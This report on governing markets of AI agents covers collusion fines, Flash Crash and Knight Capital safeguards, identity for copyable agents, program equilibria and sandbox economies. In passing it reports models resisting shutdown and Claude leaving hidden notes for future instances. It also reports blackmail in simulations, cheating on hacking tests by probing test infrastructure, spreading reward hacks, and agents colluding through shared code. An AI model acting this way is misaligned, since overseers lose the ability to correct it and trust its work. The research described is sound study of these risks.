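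A legislature could close the gap by penalising high prices or suspicious market shares without proof of an agreement, as the governance graph does. Such a law would produce the same errors as that system, and in a real market regulators would have to estimate costs that firms have reason to overstate. The legislature could instead regulate how sellers set up their agents, for instance by limiting what they can see of competitors' prices. The results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that this would sometimes help, but not if only some sellers had to comply. When they paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not, the first could set a high price and the second learned to charge a little less, and both prices could stay above cost.

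## What slows or stops automated traders when markets fail?

Fines for collusion can help even when they come late, because the firms are still trading and can change their behavior. Other market failures end in minutes, before anyone could impose a fine. Stock and futures exchanges have dealt with such failures among interacting programs the longest. Most of those programs are far simpler than a language model, but like AI agents, they act for principals, react to one another and can lose money faster than a person can intervene.

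### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the fall to the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once spent more than five hours selling as many contracts with methods that took account of price and time.

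The program sold more when trading volume rose, as though higher volume meant the market could absorb more. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new investor has arrived. Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the program sold and soon began to resell them. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before, while the price dropped another 1.7%.

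By then, unfilled bids were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, said the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes this safeguard against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so that each sale can set off the next. If such a cascade would move the price more than 6 index points in either direction, the exchange stops executing orders for five seconds. Traders can still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a single price at which trading reopens. After the pause the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly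 returned to its level before the drop.

One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. Since the fund was still selling, the recovery came from returning buyers, as one would expect if buyers had mainly lacked time.

This could happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the trading of the 16 most active high-frequency accounts on 6 May with their trading on the three previous days. The relationship between the accounts' holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. Together, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

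Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden fall so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. This made sense for each firm, but when many paused at once, the market lost many of its buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000 because the only quotes left were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept.

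The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Their rules let them cancel clearly erroneous trades, whereas filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Some firms had stayed out of the falling market partly because they feared cancellations. A firm that buys shares and resells them is left owing shares if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

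### Knight Capital and the checks before a trade

A single firm's software can also fail while the rest of the market works. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a botched installation of new code for Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, unused since 2003, that was started by the same signal as the new code. The function was meant to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that counted the shares in 2005 without retesting the rest, so it kept sending orders.

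The server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

The SEC already had a rule meant to contain such accidents, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010). Traders reach exchanges through brokers, so the rule requires each broker's systems to check orders before sending them on. The systems must check whether an order would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, whether its price or size is implausible, and whether it is an apparent duplicate. An order that fails a check should never reach the exchange, so these checks are a form of regimentation.

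Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the router. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. These positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost at once. A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router would also have revealed the fault.

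The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule. The penalty was small compared with Knight's $460 million loss, and the risk of such a loss had not made the firm careful enough. Penalties can lead a firm to invest in better controls, but they cannot deter unintended trades.

A rule that requires brokers to build controls also depends on how good those controls are. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still finds failures when it examines firms, and its *Market Access Rule* lists them in its 2026 findings. Some firms set limits too high to be useful, and some exempt certain types of order. Others raise a limit for the day without making sure it comes down again, or rely on a supplier's controls without understanding them. The list does not show how common these failures are, and successful blocks leave little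 public trace, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the rule has prevented.

Spending limits would probably not have prevented the Flash Crash, because the fund meant to sell its 75,000 contracts. FINRA also recommends checking an order's likely effect on the market, for example by comparing its size with normal daily volume. Such a check might have caught the fund's order if it had also accounted for how few buyers remained that afternoon.

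### Price bands and trading halts

A price band blocks trades outside a set range, while a halt stops all trades for a time. Suppose a share has been trading at $40 and the exchange sets a band of 5% on either side. Trades can then happen only between $38 and $42. If a customer's program orders a sale at any price and the only bid left is a penny, the order has to wait, whereas without the band the share would sell for a penny.

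The first new safeguard after the Flash Crash was a trading halt. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial in which trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. A $40 share would have stopped trading at $36 or $44. This kind of halt begins only after a large move, so it protects later traders more than those whose trades triggered it.

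Exchanges can also halt the whole market. The United States adopted market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after share prices fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, they halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997. They did so four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

The main argument against circuit breakers is that a coming halt may pull prices towards the level that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market will close when prices are down 7%, and they are down 6%. An investor who may need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell now, before trading stops, and buyers have a reason to wait. Both responses push prices closer to the 7% limit, which gives other investors the same reasons.

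Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled how a market behaves as it nears the threshold that triggers a trading halt. In the model, prices swing more, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. They report that market data support these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, simply having a circuit breaker also generally lowers prices in the model.

The evidence from real halts is mixed. A World Federation of Exchanges study of the four halts in March 2020 found that selling pressure eased afterwards and prices became more informative. Traders also tended to hold back just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade as the "magnet effect" predicts. However, the federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, and all four halts came from one crisis.

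Circuit breakers worked less well in China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of a share's own price ceiling grew six-fold, on one measure, when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt, though this result is based on a small group of shares.

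Differences in how the halts are designed may explain why these findings differ. A trader caught in a five-second pause loses very little, so it has little reason to rush to trade beforehand. The E-mini's range also moves with the price, which makes the trigger harder to foresee than a fixed percentage announced in advance. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing the halt on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen, which in theory reduces the pull toward the trigger.

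### Removing the reward for speed

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, filling the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Suppose a dealer offers 100 shares at $50.10, and news then raises their value to $51. The dealer sends a cancellation, but a faster trader's buy order arrives a microsecond earlier. The trader gains $90 at the dealer's expense by "sniping" the out-of-date price. Both have a reason to spend more on faster equipment, and the dealer has to charge other customers more to cover such losses.

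In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. It treats all messages that arrive in the same interval as simultaneous, so the dealer's cancellation counts even if it arrives after a trader's order to buy. A lead of one microsecond matters only if the batch closes within that microsecond, a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the dealer misses the news altogether, the several traders who want the 100 shares have to outbid one another. This drives the price towards $51, so most of the $90 goes to the dealer.

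Kirilenko and colleagues' data suggest that sniping is common. On the three days before the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the purchases that took up a waiting offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% in the first 100 afterwards. These figures are evidence of the problem but do not test the remedy. Chupilkin's language models did better in a call market, which is a single large batch, than in a continuous double auction, though not under the pressure of breaking news.

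Batching makes prices update less smoothly, and it does not stop a program that sells regardless of price, such as the mutual fund's. However, the auction after the five-second pause was a batch, and it gave slower buyers a chance to take part.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that these matching rules deserve as much attention as the agents. If a market rewards speed races or manipulation, training agents to behave well may not be enough, because adaptive agents will learn what is profitable. They propose describing the market's core mathematically, with orders as resources that react to produce trades. In this model, a more competitive order blocks a less competitive one, and unmatched orders stay for the next step. A designer can then try to prove that every possible run of the market respects priority, whereas a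 simulation checks only some runs.

The same description shows which trades can happen in parallel. Suppose buyers bid $10 and $9, and sellers ask $7 and $8. The exchange can match the $10 bid with the $7 ask and the $9 bid with the $8 ask at the same time, because the two trades have no orders in common. If there is only one seller, both buyers compete for the same order, and the rules have to put the $10 bid first. If the exchange instead let the first computation to finish determine which buyer trades, traders would compete on speed again.

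Inverso and colleagues propose a research programme but do not present a tested market. They recognise that such proofs cannot cover some properties. A designer may be able to prove that no executable trade is left waiting, but sniping depends on how agents respond to the rules, and stability depends on everyone in the market. The E-mini market, for example, had a clear rule of price and time priority on 6 May 2010, but a proof that its software followed that rule would not have prevented the crash.

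### When the traders share a model

In 2010 the buyers who returned after five seconds presumably thought prices had fallen too far. Agents built on the same language model may not disagree with one another in this way. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices can still reflect what people want when AI shoppers make mistakes, provided the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents err in the same direction, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

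The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose each agent's estimate of a good's value has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average estimate of N agents then has a typical error of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The table gives the result when σ is $10.

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | $7.11 | $7.07 |

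Adding more agents makes their average much more accurate if their errors are independent, but hardly helps if they share the same errors. Nobody has established ρ, the correlation between errors, for the agents now on sale. It probably varies with the task, because principals give their agents different instructions and information. But a few companies supply most of the leading models, so it would be optimistic to assume that ρ is zero.

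A pause helps traders who lack time. Language-model agents could use it better than the programs of 2010 did, for instance by checking whether a price was an error, and they would need more than five seconds if they had to consult their principals. But if the agents share a mistaken belief, they may resume the same trades after the pause. The market then needs participants who reason differently, such as people or agents built on other models, and enough time for them to act. Capable agents might also predict a halt more precisely than people do, which could strengthen the magnet effect.

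Most markets outside finance have nobody who can halt all trading. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so one piece of software could stop it. Shares traded in many places, and CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across all those venues. Agents that buy freight, advertising or shoes deal with thousands of separate sellers. A single marketplace can pause its own trading, but the agents may keep trading elsewhere.

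The company that supplies a model could stop every agent that runs on it. That would remove buyers along with sellers, as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010, and it might leave agents halfway through purchases.

Checks before a trade are easier to transfer because they need no central operator, only a point that every order must pass through. For a shopping agent, that point could be the wallet or card issuer, which already has to track total spending across shops. The issuer or wallet could also compare purchases with the principal's instructions, as Knight's router failed to do with its orders, and block a second pair of shoes when the principal asked for one. A single marketplace could adopt batching on its own, which could also counter agents' habit of accepting the first proposal. Neither measure would detect ten thousand agents making the same reasonable-looking purchase at once.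 Detecting that would require seeing many principals' orders together, which few institutions outside the exchanges can do.

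## Do institutions built for people fit agents that can be copied?

Contracts, reputations and fines depend on facts about people so ordinary that the rules rarely mention them. A person who signs a contract in March is still around in June, when the work is due. There is only one of them, so a broken promise goes on the right person's record. They also have savings and a reputation they want to keep.

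Institutions built for people rely on assumptions that do not hold reliably for AI agents. An agent's principal can delete it after a task, so a later complaint cannot reach it. The principal can also run fifty copies at once, and a record of what "the agent" did may describe only one of them. A copy with a new account and an empty wallet has no reputation or money to lose. The law can hold the principal liable, but a buyer who has lost $10 will rarely sue and may not know whom to sue.

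### Discarding a bad record

Suppose agent B sells its $10 translations to many buyers, who all pay in advance. As before, B earns $4 by delivering and $10 by defaulting. The marketplace shows every account's history, and nobody buys from an account that has defaulted. If B can't change accounts, defaulting earns it an extra $6 once but loses it $4 on every later order, so B earns more by delivering if it expects at least two more orders. If new accounts are free, B can default, abandon the account and open another, earning $10 on every order.

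The marketplace could charge a $7 fee for each new account, which is more than a default adds to B's earnings. Or it could take the $7 as a deposit, return it when an account closes in good standing, and keep it after a default. The table shows what B earns from ten orders.

| B's plan | Free accounts | $7 fee | $7 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every order | $40 | $33 | $40 |
| Default every time and re-enter | $100 | $30 | $30 |
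| Deliver nine, default on the last | $46 | $39 | $39 |

Both charges make repeated defaulting less profitable than honesty, but only the deposit deters a default on the last order, because the fee is gone whether or not the agent defaults. This matters for agents that principals create for one job and then delete. The fee would also keep out an honest agent with only one translation to sell, because it would have to pay $7 to earn $4.

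In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for people on the early internet. They point out that a deposit needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, while a fee does not. But a fee high enough to restrain rich users may exclude poor ones. With software agents, speed is also a problem. If B can take 100 orders before the first buyer complains, it gains an extra $600 by defaulting on all of them. A single $7 deposit would not deter that, so the marketplace would have to hold $7 for every open order.

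Without fees or deposits, people protect themselves by treating newcomers badly. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that if new identities are free, the population is large, and players sometimes make mistakes, then no equilibrium supports substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. In their model, the dues use up about 5% of the possible gains if a tenth of the players leave each period, and about 14% if a quarter leave. Agents that exist for only one task would increase turnover, and so increase this loss.

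Friedman and Resnick also propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per market, and a cryptographic method stops the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. People then can't discard a bad record, but they don't have to reveal their names. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to principals, because a principal could get around a limit of one per agent by making another agent. All of a principal's copies would then share one record.

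### One copy, three legal meanings

A record shows how skilled a seller is and gives the seller a reason to behave. A copy of a good translator translates equally well from its first day, so the original's record is fair evidence of the copy's skill. But copying can weaken the reason to behave. If every copy starts with that record and its own account, a principal can build one good record and then have fifty copies default once each, earning an extra $300 in total.

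Whether a copy inherits records, debts or property depends on how the rules classify the copy. Gurney and Morstatter simulated three sets of rules, each of which classifies copies differently. Sixteen providers each had a route-planning program, and the simulation made one exact copy of each. Eight customers posted 64 tasks, with payments set aside in advance, and the tasks had to share four computing slots.

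| What the copy counts as | Who owes the work | Who gets the payment | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The supplier that takes the task | The same supplier | 40 |
| Capacity licensed from the original provider | A temporary executor with no account | The provider | 24, plus 64 temporary executors |
| A successor to the original provider | The original and its successor jointly | Whichever does the work | 40 |

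A successor takes on the original's standing commitments but not its money. None of these differences shows up in the technical log.

All 64 tasks succeeded and the providers started with no money, so the simulation did not include the cases where the differences between the rules would matter most. Suppose a copy's mistake causes a customer a loss much larger than the price of the task. If the copy is a new supplier, the customer has a claim against an account that may be empty. If it is licensed capacity, the executor that owed the work never had an account and no longer exists. If it is a successor, the customer can also claim against the original, so a provider can't escape a commitment by copying itself. However, an honest provider might then avoid useful copying because it could have to pay for a copy's failures. Gurney and Morstatter did not test incentives or efficiency, so the simulation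 gives no reason to prefer one of these rules.

### Tying many processes to one name

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to hold copyable AI agents accountable. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an act to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the group of AI processes that share a set of goals. They think the law needs both because principals often cannot foresee or prevent what their agents do, so the law should also give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

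To deter misconduct, a penalty has to fall on the right unit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds everyone blames on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did while Betty carries on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

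Copies of a language model could resemble either pair of twins. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models behave as if the survival of a copy matters to them, although the added wording may have increased resistance only because it made the prompt more alarming.

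The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It receives a secret digital key when it registers. An agent with the key can act for the company and issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Sellers check each token against a public registry, and a purchase above the limit fails. Every act with a valid token counts as the company's, so sellers do not need to know how many copies of an agent there are, or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's.

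Thick identity is then supposed to emerge by itself. The agent with the key needs the company's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share those goals. Companies that give power to the wrong agents waste their assets and fail. The survivors should act like coherent agents and respond to fines.

This prediction is least convincing for short-lived agents. An agent that will exist for an hour may lose nothing if the company fails next month. Competition may also fail to eliminate a badly run company before it harms somebody. And owners can abandon an A-corp as B abandoned its account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from creating a new company for every copy. But these costs work like B's fee or deposit, so they deter only misconduct that earns less than the company stands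 to lose.

Other scholars object to the whole approach. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personhood, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. A company run by agents may have no such person. The law professor Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime.

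CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), also by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, replies that agents are entering the economy anyway, so the choice is whether they do so anonymously. It criticises a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026, which would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to pay for harm its agents cause, but the bill provides no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent was responsible.

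### When should a marketplace forget?

Once a marketplace can tell agents apart, it has to decide how long to keep records of what they did. Hadfield and Koh survey economic theory on this question. Records can sustain cooperation even between strangers who will never meet again, because future partners can see bad behaviour and punish it, though keeping records for longer is not always better.

One reason is that everyone makes mistakes. Suppose players in the model by Friedman and Resnick cannot change identities, and each accidentally does the wrong thing 1% of the time. If they punish a defector for only one round, they keep at least 98% of the possible gains. If everyone instead stops cooperating for good after the first defection, a single mistake is enough to bring average gains down to zero. Blacklisting only the individual is less drastic, but an agent that fails one delivery in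 a hundred will still be blacklisted after about 100 deliveries on average, which a fast agent might make in an hour.

Hadfield and Koh cite other reasons to limit records. Buyers may all choose a few sellers with long, favourable histories, so equally good newcomers never get the chance to build their own. Erasing records can also benefit traders who stay in the market only briefly.

These arguments support having a marketplace erase records by a general rule, not letting agents choose what to erase. If agents can delete complaints, buyers learn nothing from a clean record. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if players are long-lived, but it can sometimes survive if they live for a medium length of time. It is unclear how this applies to software agents, whose principals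 can choose how long they last, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the agent keep the record.

Deleting an agent may not erase its memories. Hadfield and Koh report that during safety testing, Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself because it expected to lose its memory.

They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. Such sales could solve the problem of the last order, although they sound like an invitation to fraud. An agent that is about to disappear has no future business to protect, but if its principal can sell the account's good name, a default would destroy the name's value. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Steven Tadelis in which selling names has this effect. In another of his models, skilled traders may sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name becomes weaker evidence of skill.

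### Commitments that people cannot make

Software agents can also let others inspect how they will decide, which people can't do. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could make promises credible. In his model, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own.

In the flooding game described earlier, the agents get $3 each if both use the database moderately and $1 each if both flood it. If only one floods, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If both submit the program "Be moderate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise flood," both are moderate and get $3. If one agent switches to a different program, the other's program floods, and the agent that switched gets at most $1. Neither gains by switching, so moderation is an equilibrium even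 in a single round, without a fine, a reputation or a contract. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both flood. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, shorter than a set limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs do cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though the reasoning seems circular because each has to prove what the other will do.

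*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another approach, which can handle programs that are hard to interpret. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The chain of nested simulations ends when a program cooperates unconditionally. If the probability of this is 5%, the chain averages 20 runs. With three players, each run would start almost two more on average, so the number of runs would grow exponentially.

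Inspection doesn't guarantee a fair result. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. For example, A's program could flood 60% of the time if B's program accepts this and stays moderate, and flood all the time otherwise. If B accepts, A would average $4.20 and B would average $1.20, which is still more than the $1 at most that B would get by refusing.

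Language models can already read and write programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when the names in the code were meaningless strings.

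Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. Agents instructed to deceive gained little from it. But when the researchers simulated evolution, with successful types spreading, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their own score took over.

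Duclaux and colleagues found more cooperation with eight simple programs. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation when the programs could read each other's full code, and giving the programs less information generally reduced cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because agents that are supposed to check one another's work could use the same transparency to collude. Competing sellers' pricing agents could also use it to collude.

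A real agent is much harder to inspect than these programs. Its behaviour depends on its instructions and memory as well as the billions of numbers in its model, so two copies of a model that work for different principals are not identical programs. The other side also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A practical solution would be for each agent to write a short program for a single deal and submit it to the marketplace, which would show it to the other side and then run it. The agents would then have to trust the marketplace instead of each other.

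## Can market rules make up for agents with untrustworthy goals?

A marketplace that runs agents' code for them can operate without anyone knowing the agents' goals. Some researchers hope that, with the right institutions, a whole economy could also be safe even if nobody can tell what goals its agents have.

Unknown goals are a real problem, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues survey the evidence in a companion paper on the theory behind their experiment on penalties for collusion. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program seemed to have learned to fetch the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Its behaviour in training had fitted the goal of fetching the coin and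 the goal of reaching the end equally well. In more recent simulations, leading language models sometimes used blackmail while acknowledging that this violated policy.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that training alone gives agents only norms, such as "sellers must not agree prices with one another". They use Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's scheme for describing institutions, in which a norm becomes a rule when it gains an "or else", such as a fine. People often follow norms without the threat of a penalty, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Since AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, the companion paper proposes relying on explicit penalties.

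Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Distributional AGI Safety*, but they start from a different worry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of agents rather than in a single system. For example, one agent could divide up the work on a financial report, a second could find the company filings, a third could extract the figures and a fourth could analyse them, though none could write the report alone. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards on how agents deal with one another.

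The two papers differ in how much they ask of institutions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that agents "may retain arbitrary internal goals" as long as misconduct doesn't pay. Tomašev and colleagues make market design one of four layers of defence, along with minimum standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation, and they say that agents "must all be individually aligned". The bolder claim depends on four premises:

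1. Whatever an agent wants, it behaves differently when the consequences change.
2. The rules forbid the conduct that would do serious harm.
3. Breaches are costly enough, and detection likely enough, that breaking the rules doesn't pay.
4. Agents and their owners cannot disable or rewrite the rules.

If all four are true, nobody needs to know the agents' goals.

### Do penalties work whatever the goal?

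The companion paper's penalties work like the fine in the flooding game, by making an agent lose more from a breach than it could gain. But a marketplace can take away only things like money and access, and how much losing them matters to an agent depends on its goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a copy of itself running where its owner cannot delete it. A $1,000 fine matters to this agent only if the money would have helped it do that. If a single breach would achieve the goal permanently, no later fine can outweigh the gain. A marketplace that doesn't know an agent's goals therefore cannot know how large a fine has to be to deter it.

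One reply is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, computing power and continued existence, so the threat of losing them should deter almost any agent. This argument is plausible for everyday misconduct but least convincing for the most dangerous breaches, which would give the agent a great deal of money or computing power, or put it out of the institution's reach.

Today's agents don't always respond to consequences. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles and checked whether the models solved them honestly or looked up the answers. A prompt that listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

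*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the first premise. In experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, some of which tricked an automatic check instead of solving the problem. Most agents copied a trick even when it was labeled as rejected. They had no reason to expect it to work the second time, so they don't seem to have been weighing the consequences.

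Cheating also spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These experiments used rejection rather than fines, so Vaid's results don't show that fines fail. The results do suggest that a marketplace should be careful about letting agents read how others broke its rules. Tomašev and colleagues would keep a permanent log of agents' transactions but let only vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems see reports of weaknesses and incidents.

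### How much can an agent lose?

A penalty cannot take more than an agent has. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that agents put down a stake before they accept a high-consequence task. An agent would lose its stake if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

Suppose the overseer catches half of all breaches. A $2,000 stake then deters breaches worth up to $1,000 to the agent, while deterring a $50,000 breach would require a $100,000 stake. Large stakes are expensive even for honest agents. An agent with 1,000 open jobs would have $2 million tied up in $2,000 stakes. If the overseer also wrongly faulted one honest job in a hundred, an honest agent would lose an average of $20 per job, and jobs that earned less would not be worth taking. Stakes are therefore better suited to a few large jobs with clear results than to thousands of small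 ones.

The overseer also needs the right definition of a breach. For example, the thresholds in the collusion experiment may have left firms a way to raise prices without crossing them. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just below any fixed limit, so they propose varying the triggers and keeping them secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want triggers and penalties to be published, as in their experiment, because agents can respond only to penalties they can foresee. A marketplace could do some of both, as tax authorities do when they publish the law and the penalties but not how they choose whom to audit.

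Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also argue that it is much easier to check an institution than the agents in it. With 1,000 agents, an inspector would have to examine each agent and each of the 499,500 possible pairs, because two agents that are harmless alone may do harm together. Someone would have to check an institution's design only once, then keep track of the 1,000 agents' standings.

This comparison leaves out much of the work. Watching agents one at a time does not reveal coordination between them. The program that looked for collusion in the group's own experiment had to compare two firms' output, and with 1,000 sellers it would have to compare pairs or larger groups. Checking the design also requires confirming that penalties exceed the gains from misconduct, and those gains depend on the agents.

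### A separate economy for agents

A designer who doubts that penalties will prevent every breach can also limit how far the damage spreads. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. These economies can be planned or arise spontaneously, and they vary in permeability, which is how freely money, goods and shocks pass between them and the human economy. The table gives an example of each combination.

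| | Nearly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A laboratory market with play money | A marketplace whose tokens people can exchange for dollars |
| **Spontaneous** | Agents that trade mainly with each other because few human businesses accept them | Agents that use ordinary cards in ordinary shops |

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that a spontaneous and permeable agent economy will emerge by default. No single company or government controls how permeable it is, because that results from many separate decisions. For example, a shop that turned agents away to protect the wider economy would mostly lose sales to other shops.

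Completely sealing off the agents would make their economy useless, since they could not book a hotel or order steel. But every channel that lets agents do something useful in the outside world can also let harm out, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the leakage problem.

One compromise is to give agents their own currency and control its conversion into ordinary money. Suppose a marketplace sells tokens for $1 each and keeps the dollars in reserve. On an ordinary day, principals convert 250,000 tokens back into dollars, and each dollar they withdraw enables a trade that gains them 10 cents. One night, a group of agents exploits a flaw and steals 4 million tokens. The next day, the staff discover the theft and freeze and return the stolen tokens that haven't yet been converted, but they cannot recover the rest. The table assumes that the thieves use up the entire daily conversion limit,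 and that ordinary trades requiring conversions above the limit never happen.

| Daily limit on conversion | Stolen money that gets out | Gains from trade lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $5.5 million |
| No conversion | $0 | $9.1 million |

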